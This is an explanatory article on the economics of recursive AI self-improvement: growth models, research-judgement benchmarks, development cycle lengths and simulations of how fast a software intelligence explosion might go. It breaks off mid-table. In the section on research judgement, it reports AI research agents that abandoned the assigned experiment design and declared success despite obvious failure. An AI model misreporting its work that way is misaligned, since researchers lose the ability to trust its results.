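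Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the same idea to whole economies in their 2017 paper. When tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, growth depends on whichever tasks improve most slowly. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Tadepalli says this is why the three economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

The tenfold limit assumes that nobody can reorganise the remaining work. A team might instead run a hundred cheap automated trials where a person used to think hard about which three to run. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the most that a team can achieve with unlimited AI labour is:

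maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the output of the human researchers alone, and α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between labour and experiment compute. With α at 90%, the maximum output is 10 times the human output if σ is 0, 100 times if σ is 0.5, and about 370 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. No one has measured σ for research tasks, and Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

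### Two conditions for an explosion

There is still a ceiling under any of these values, so an explosion requires the ceiling to keep rising. In Tadepalli's model of how that could happen, people can do every research task, and AI can do a share α of them. The company assigns people and AI to tasks to get the most research done, and research raises the general level of AI technology according to Jones's law.

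Better technology helps research in two ways:

- Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. If technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta).
- Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If technology improves by 1%, the share that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu).

Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. Tadepalli doubts that quantity can replace quality in research as a whole, but assumes it can within a single task.

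The table shows how the two combine. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human team would produce alone, with σ set to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 101 | 9,920 | 1,000,000 |

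Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, which moves a company to the right in the table. In the 90% row, growing that workforce from 100 to 10,000 times the human one less than doubles output, because people can't keep up with their tenth of the work. A company moves down the table as its AI becomes capable of more tasks, but that stops helping too. With an AI workforce 100 times the human one, going from 99% to 99.9% of tasks adds nothing, because the same workforce has to cover more tasks. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and their progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

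An explosion therefore requires both of these to be true:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles each time accumulated research doubles. This is r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles each time accumulated research doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. For example, if λ = 1, β = 0.5, η = 1, μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, efficiency returns are 2 but capability returns are 0.8, so progress eventually slows down.

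Neither condition requires AI to do all of the research. Progress will accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

### What time horizons imply about automation

Tadepalli estimates r, the efficiency returns, at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Capability returns are harder to estimate because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers these returns from METR's time horizons in three steps.

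First, he assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that would take a person longer. Second, he estimates how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, using 96 tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete. The fitted curve implies that, above four hours, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Third, he uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute.

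The formula is:

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here k (1.31) describes how quickly long tasks become rare, s (0.46) is software's share, g_h (1.93 a year) is the growth rate of the time horizon, and g_R (0.86) is the growth rate of research staff. The result ranges from 0.60 to 8.22, with a central value of 3.45, at which each doubling of accumulated research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold.

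The estimate of k rests on little data, since only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5. Starting the curve at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 would reduce them about as much. Both changes together would reduce them to 0.53, well below the threshold. Because the plausible ranges for k and σ extend further below the central values than above them, the median in Tadepalli's simulations is 2.01 rather than 3.45.

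A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. An expert might need only an hour to choose between two research directions, but that choice might be harder for AI than a programming task that would take the expert a week.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of training or experiment compute, which could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold. But it also treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as an ordinary efficiency gain, which may understate what such AI could do.

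### When the easy improvements run out

Tadepalli treats technology as a single quantity, so an improvement has the same effect on later research whether a person or an AI found it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, track which kinds of improvement are left. They compare research to picking apples from a tree, where AI agents are like cheap, fast robots that can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

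With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with λ, their equation is:

apples left = h · e^(−m·x − n·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−m·x)

Agents can reach a share h of the apples. Spending on people is x and spending on agents is y. People find apples at rate m, and agents find them at rate n. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

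Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples. If they start with an untouched tree, they will eventually leave 40%, however much a company spends on them. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, agents can reduce the share remaining from 50% to 20%. That beats the best human result by a wide margin, but the agents can then pick no more. A company would use agents until they were no longer worth the money, then go back to paying people, whose work removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as before.

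An impressive result from an agent therefore does not show that the agent could repeat it. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied optimisation problem, but running the agent twice would not give twice as much.

Their evidence includes two efforts to speed up the training of small language models. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code of one such model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real, but most of these changes adjusted existing settings. The second effort was a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible. People had contributed a new optimiser called Muon, which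 cut training time by 21% and has since been used in several large models. AI's patches each cut training time by about 1%.

Agents could still cause an explosion in this model, because each generation's improvements help to build the next generation, which can reach higher. Whether they do depends on how many improvements lie just above the current reach. If each improvement adds half a unit to the next generation's reach, and one more unit of reach exposes three new improvements, the next gain is 1.5 units and the gains keep growing. If one more unit exposes only one improvement, the next gain is half a unit and the process dies out.

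A smooth record of progress can't rule the model out, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents. Three comparisons would be more informative:

- Give the same agent twice the budget on the same problem. If it has picked all it can reach, the extra money will buy almost nothing.
- Start an agent from code that people improved, and again from equally good code that a similar agent improved. The model predicts a much smaller gain in the second case.
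- Record how far each new generation gets beyond the point where the last one stopped, with the same chips and no human help. Growing gains would be a sign of self-sustaining progress.

No published experiment does all of this, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved their result, compared with 43% for the much newer Claude Fable 5.1. So newer models take longer to run out of improvements, at least within 40 hours.

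Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, for original ideas. Every component was already in the published literature. This may not support the apple-picking model, because the human experts who tried the same problems did not invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the problems may not need it.

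### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI can also improve some parts of AI software much faster than others, which is one reason why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. A spurt can stall even if the part that AI improves has no limit of its own. Suppose a system has two necessary components whose compute costs add up. Its overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each component:

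1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI can improve only the second component. This might be the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, which an agent can test in minutes. If each component initially uses 50 units of compute, the results are as follows.

| Gain in the second component | Total compute used | Overall gain in efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
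| 2-fold | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The system can never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start, however good the second component becomes. The last column shows an elasticity that forms one link in the feedback loop. As it falls towards zero, the loop through AI's own improvements stops working, even if AI keeps getting better at improving the second component. The loop would start again only if AI learned to improve the first component too.

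Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster or finding better ways to prompt them. They expect less help with model architecture, where a fair test can require an expensive training run. The low scores of leading models on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks fit this pattern.

Abilities could also improve unevenly in a different way, with AI software accelerating but having little effect elsewhere. The software loop requires only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms. Broad abilities, such as those needed to run a business, also depend on algorithms, but they may require data that AI research does not produce. Suppose the total elasticity of the software loop is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also makes broad abilities 0.3% less responsive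 to further gains, the corresponding total for broad abilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so they do not accelerate.

The distinction between narrow and broad acceleration is blurry because much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check. A narrow acceleration could therefore still have large effects in those fields.

### Whether AI has research judgement

People most often name judgement, or "taste", as the last part of research left to humans. Judgement here means deciding which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out.

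*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn an idea into a research paper. Three failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods for planning in a simulated world. After only 1% of the training steps, it replaced the design with a simpler, more familiar one, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. The fourth attempt produced a paper about why a method for detecting harmful prompts fails, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted it. Trehan and Chopra list six recurring problems, including weak judgement in designing experiments and declaring success despite obvious failure. One possible cause is that published research seldom explains why the obvious approach doesn't work, so models have few examples to learn from.

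The agents in that study used models from 2025, and at least one kind of judgement has improved a great deal since. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much experiment time a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (range 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, however, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

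This matters when compute for experiments is scarce, because a researcher who needs half as many hours of trials can do twice as much research with the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, in what they call a naive extrapolation. The forecast chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement sustains the acceleration, rose from 51% to 88%. Their problems ran on one chip and came with a quick, reliable score, which research at the leading companies often lacks. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance.

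TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, so it can't show whether AI would choose a good one. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and asked them to propose follow-up experiments, rank them and predict the results. Other AI systems then ran and judged all 415 proposals. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top-ranked proposals were better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first one each model wrote down. Since AI systems did the judging, the study can't show what experienced researchers would think of the proposals.

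*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to write. The models often identified the right topics and methods, but reached only 18% of the human level at matching the specific ideas that people pursued. The low match could mean that the models found good ideas that people missed, but this is less likely because expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that matched no human paper.

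Training may close part of this gap. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained to predict which of two ideas would score better on a benchmark did so more accurately than leading models without that training. But this method still requires a benchmark to determine which idea was better, and the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

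AI can already match experts at choosing experiments for a well-defined problem, but the evidence that it can choose the problems is weak. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. If setting the agenda takes 5% of researchers' time and nobody can reorganise that work, AI could speed up research at most 20-fold until it learned to set the agenda as well.

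### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because of three kinds of friction.

First, agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers balance many. Lowering a model's prediction error might not make it more useful, and improving one skill can damage another. Lambert thinks the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training.

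The second is that agents working in parallel get in each other's way or repeat each other's ideas. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. In Kanke's study, the four larger models worked on one of the papers both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts proposed the same experiment first. But that experiment checked an argument in the paper's appendix that its method was correct, and human researchers might have converged on it too.

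In the growth equation, this second friction is a low λ. Existing estimates of r come from human researchers, who differ more from each other than copies of a model do. If people have λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. If AI copies duplicate so much work that their λ is only 0.3, r falls to 0.75 and the acceleration dies out. This is Lambert's strongest point, because it would change whether the acceleration continues and not just how fast it is. But he doesn't measure the duplication, and companies could reduce it by running several different models or giving each copy different instructions.

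Readers of Interconnects raised other objections. One asked whether much of research might eventually be turned into tasks that are easy to check, which agents could do in huge numbers with little friction. Another asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". A third thought "lossy" was the wrong word, since the essay mostly argues that bottlenecks prevent an explosion, not that improving one ability makes others worse. Lambert replied that the idea needed a name to catch on.

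Lambert's argument is weakest on whether these frictions will last. Limits on how many agents a person can direct will matter less if AI learns to direct them, and TasteVal suggests that AI is quickly getting better at designing experiments, at least. The third friction, company politics, looks even less likely to last. Lambert doubts that companies will give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because people will keep competing for it. But if those automated researchers found savings worth more than the chips they used, a company would have a strong financial reason to give them more.

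## How the length of each development cycle limits the acceleration

A better AI system speeds up research only after a company has designed, trained, tested and deployed it. The growth equation leaves out these delays. In the equation, a gain in efficiency immediately adds AI researchers, so progress follows a smooth curve, whereas real progress comes in steps.

Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time, a term he borrows from population biology and epidemiology. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from the speaker it is connected to. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but steps in AI development can take months or years.

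### Growth in steps of fixed length

When r is above 1, the growth equation has a vertical asymptote, meaning that efficiency passes every finite level before a certain date. In the earlier example with r = 2, that date came after about 20.5 months. Ord points out that an asymptote requires improvements to compound infinitely many times before that date. If every cycle takes the same time, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains are.

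The table applies this to the same example (λ = 1, β = 0.5, and a first doubling that takes six months in the smooth version). In the two right-hand columns, researchers make discoveries throughout each cycle, but those discoveries enlarge the AI workforce only when the cycle ends.

| Month | Efficiency with no delay | With 3-month cycles | With 6-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
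| 12 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 68 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 24 | infinite since month 20.5 | 88 | 24 |
| 30 | – | 9,100 | 140 |
| 36 | – | 90 billion | 2,800 |

The delay postpones the growth a great deal but doesn't stop it from accelerating. With six-month cycles, efficiency rises 1.7-fold in the first cycle, 1.9-fold in the second and about 20-fold in the sixth. (Physical limits would intervene long before 90 billion.) The threshold stays where it was, too. If T is the length of a cycle and A_n is efficiency after n cycles, Jones's law gives:

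(A_(n+1) / A_n)^β = 1 + constant · T · A_n^(λ−β)

The gain per cycle grows if λ > β, which is again the condition r > 1. A longer cycle slows the process but does not change whether the gain per cycle grows or shrinks.

### How quickly the cycles would have to shorten

Cycles might also get shorter as AI researchers improve. Ord's theorem states what it would take to bring the asymptote back. With T_n as the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n as the gain it brings:

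A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite

For A to have a vertical asymptote, infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite and there is an asymptote, even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A.

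That second process would take about 101 years to reach its asymptote and would be far behind the first for almost all of that time. So the theorem is a poor guide to which process is more dangerous or arrives sooner.

Ord's clearest example of shrinking cycles is a simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 model. AI systems develop faster computers, and each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed at which they do research. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and the infinite series ends after 4 years. Solomonoff's own equations were continuous and included spending. If a company's first-year spending bought as much AI capacity as the entire human computer science community, computing power became infinite after 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it took 21.51 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that machine speed doesn't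 have to double with each generation for the series to end in finite time. It is enough for speed to grow with the square of the number of generations, but growth in direct proportion to that number is too slow.

If no cycle can take less than three months, Solomonoff's doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. After 4 years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows exponentially at a steady 16-fold a year.

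Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. He sketches an explosion in which growth first accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, then settles into a fast exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability. Ord is generally sceptical, and said in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion. But he also warns that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress each year.

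The exponential phase in this sketch requires every cycle to multiply ability by the same factor. If r stays above 1, as in the table, the factor grows, so progress keeps accelerating even with cycles of fixed length. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, which few people expected, but it rules out an intelligence explosion only if something also limits how much each generation can improve on the last.

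Doubling times can fall even if development cycles stay the same length. If three successive six-month cycles improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, the average doubling time in each cycle falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, separately for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

### Why training takes months

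Retraining is the most obvious limit on how short a development cycle can be, because many improvements take effect only in a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Part of this length is a choice. A company that starts training earlier can use its chips for longer before a given release date, but it has to start with older algorithms and hardware. At some point the extra time is no longer worth it. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys improving 1.35-fold, the growth rates are 1.10 and 0.30, and the longest worthwhile run is:

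1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months, and expects companies to reach this limit around 2027. By the same formula, the limit would fall to about 44 days in an intelligence explosion where chips stopped improving but algorithms doubled in efficiency every month. Companies would have a strong reason to shorten their runs, since a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

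### Whether retraining would block an explosion

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson first estimates how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, his rough estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. The growth equation also gives five for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the earlier example in which each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%.

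Retraining adds a second step to the loop, so doubling the overall pace requires halving the time each step takes. After five doublings of software, the AI researchers find improvements twice as fast. A sixth doubling can then go into speed instead of ability: the company trains an equally capable model with half the compute, so the same chips finish in half the time. The pace now doubles every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where every doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, a much larger delay.

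Retraining need not stop the acceleration, because it adds one doubling to a number of doublings that was already finite. But this argument requires training to keep getting faster, and Davidson notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies cannot spread the work across enough chips. Training is a long sequence of steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely.

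Davidson's simple simulation gives a larger delay. It begins just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI that can do all AI research. At that point, algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The version with retraining splits compute equally between finding better algorithms and training. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model. In practice, some limit outside the model would stop the growth.

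| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first run took 100 days and about twice as long if it took 30. The delay is larger than the 20% in the simpler analysis because the simulation begins with long training runs and very fast research, while the simpler analysis assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up. Retraining would therefore delay the explosion more if fully automated research arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months of full automation unless training runs have already become shorter or AI can improve a great deal without retraining.

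Some of the slowdown in the simulation comes from sharing the chips rather than from waiting. Giving research only half of the compute would by itself double the time, which accounts for roughly the whole delay in most of the 30-day cases. The simulation can still reach infinity because it updates the model continuously instead of training a new one from scratch. By Ord's theorem, it never would if runs had a minimum length, so the results are best read as rough estimates of the delay before growth becomes extremely fast.

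### Shorter runs and improvements without retraining

A company can use a gain in training efficiency partly to shorten training runs and partly to train more capable models. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company uses a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Forethought suggests that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, run length could eventually approach zero.

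Training runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero. If successive runs took 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 days, with the gap above 20 days halving each time, no run would ever take less than 20 days. Ord expects training times to reach some minimum of this kind. But a fall from three months to three weeks would allow about four times as many generations a year, so the disagreement over whether there is a minimum is smaller than it looks.

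AI can also improve between training runs, as developers refine its prompts and scaffolding or fine-tune it briefly. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it runs faster, lets developers get more work out of their AI researchers on the same chips. Forethought expects a retraining bottleneck to push companies towards such methods, or towards new ways of modifying parts of an existing model.

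Ord doubts that these fast loops can sustain an explosion by themselves. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but the underlying model would stay the same, and he expects the gains to run out quickly. A mixture seems more plausible, in which many quick improvements between training runs make AI researchers more productive and so help them prepare a better next model. Post-training gains of the size Forethought reports would then matter even if each kind could be used only once per generation.

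The time needed for testing may limit how short a development cycle can become. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that the increasing resources needed for validation may limit growth. Suppose a company spends two months designing a model, three months training it and one month testing it. Even if AI made design and training instantaneous, the cycle would still take a month, a sixth of the original length. If more capable systems needed longer tests, cycles could start getting longer again.

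### Why fast progress need not be self-amplifying

The length of a cycle affects how fast a gain spreads through the loop. Whether the gain grows or fades on the way is a separate matter, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures it with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (recursive gain × share that gets through) / hardening

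Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The share that gets through is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. Hardening is how quickly research becomes less productive as AI advances. If ability is measured by the logarithm of efficiency, the recursive gain is λ and the hardening is β. Since r = λ/β, the reproduction number is r multiplied by the share that gets through.

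Suppose a lucky discovery puts one of two identical companies 1% ahead. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the reproduction number is 1.5 if each gain reaches the next system in full, so the lead grows. If only 60% of each gain reaches the next system, the number is 0.9 and the lead shrinks. Slow reviews or failed integration could therefore end self-amplification even when r is above 1.

The delay limits how fast the lead can grow. Burtsev shows that the lead's growth rate cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year delay, the lead can grow at most 1.5-fold every half-year, or 2.25-fold a year, no matter how many researchers the company employs.

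More staff or chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, because a company that works faster also uses up the easier improvements faster. A company can therefore make rapid progress even while every gain from its own AI fades. A reproduction number slightly above 1 may at first produce too little acceleration for anyone to notice.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which research approaches a fixed limit. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to the limit after 24 years and 80% of the way after 96. With weak feedback, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches 80% after 74 years instead of 96. With the strongest feedback, AI reaches 50% after 4.5 years and 80% after 4.95, but the reproduction number then falls below 1 as AI nears the limit. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, not to forecast dates, and nobody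 has measured the recursive gain or the share that gets through.

Measurements from one company might not be enough, because companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements. If both made an equal advance, the next round of advances would be 1.2 times as large, rather than 0.7 times. Progress across the industry could therefore be self-amplifying even if no one could tell from a single company's records.

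## How fast and how far an explosion would go

An explosion can accelerate and still be small. If r starts barely above 1, progress may speed up for a few months and then slow down. Progress that slows from the start can still add up to a lot if the initial jump is big enough, as in the earlier case with r = 0.7.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once AI takes over all the research at an AI company. They define this as the point when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume the company gets no more chips and never pauses to check that its new systems are safe or to let people understand them.

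### The three main inputs

Davidson and Houlden draw each input at random from a range and run the simulation many times.

| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Surveys and a simple formula, then lowered by judgement |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | One measured value and five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 | Mostly judgement |

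The formula for the initial speed-up assumes that labour contributes half of research effort and that λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work, is 0.6. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Multiplying the two gives a total speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys that asked AI researchers in three different ways gave 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements by then.

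Their r starts from the estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. Upward adjustments like those in Forethought's earlier estimate raise it to 4. It then falls to 1.2 after allowing for fixed chips and for returns that will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over the research. Only one of the five adjustments comes directly from measured rates of progress. This r already allows for fixed experiment compute, so it is comparable to Ho and Whitfill's corrected values. Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.32, from OpenAI's inputs, is below the range.

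### One path through the model

Davidson and Houlden count a software improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress, with growing compute responsible for the rest. A normal year of AI progress is therefore worth eight doublings of software.

The time each doubling takes depends on the one before:

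next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles, with a median of 0.3. The value of r falls by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes an eighth of three months, or about 11 days. The limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, so r falls by about 0.014 with each doubling. The second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) times as long as the first, or 97%. The table shows the later doublings.

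| Doublings so far | r | Days for the next doubling | Months since the start | Years of progress at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 9 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 12 | 9.4 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 113 | 32 | 6.25 |

Progress accelerates for only the first 15 doublings, a sixth of the way to the limit. After two and a half years, software is improving more slowly than it did before AI took over the research.

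On the median path, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. If software improved at a constant eight times the recent pace, the year would bring 4. So nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mostly keeps the pace from dropping.

These results depend heavily on r. If r is 2.4 and the other inputs stay the same, ten years of progress take less than six months, and software doubles in under five hours at the peak. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.32, the initial jump fades so quickly that the first year brings only about 0.8 years of progress.

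The peak of five hours is hard to take literally, since no company could train and test a new model that quickly. Davidson and Houlden ran a variant in which training has to get shorter as research speeds up, and found that their results barely changed. But the variant assumes training runs can keep getting shorter, which would be false if there is a minimum time between model generations.

The assumption about parallel work is also doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 23% both at the start and after a year on the median path, when the improvements are already worth as much as a 30-billion-fold increase in researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to this feature of standard growth models, because extra researchers help only if there are different useful tasks they can do at the same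 time. It still concludes that automated research would probably produce an explosion.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find a roughly 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%.

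They also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%, but this is a separate result and the match is a coincidence. Research that starts out 32 times as fast as before passes three years of progress within seven months even with an r of 0.8, while research that starts only twice as fast falls far short of that even with an r of 1.1.

AI took about three years to progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and another three to reach o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. An explosion would begin with AI that already matches human researchers, so three years' worth of progress would take it well beyond them. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress would be a millionfold increase. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that this might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers,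 each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

They think 30 years of progress could not happen in one year without a radically new approach to AI, because software would have to become 10^30 times as efficient.

In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one then rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden say their overall conclusion survives, and attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they use when the simulation starts earlier. Their explanation is reasonable, but the increase also shows how easily changes to uncertain inputs can nearly double the chance of an extreme outcome.

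### How far software is from its limits

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software in two steps, using human learning as a halfway point.

By one estimate, a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, the estimated gap ranges from 100 to a million times.

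The second step is how much more efficient than human learning AI training could become. They list seven possible sources of improvement.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
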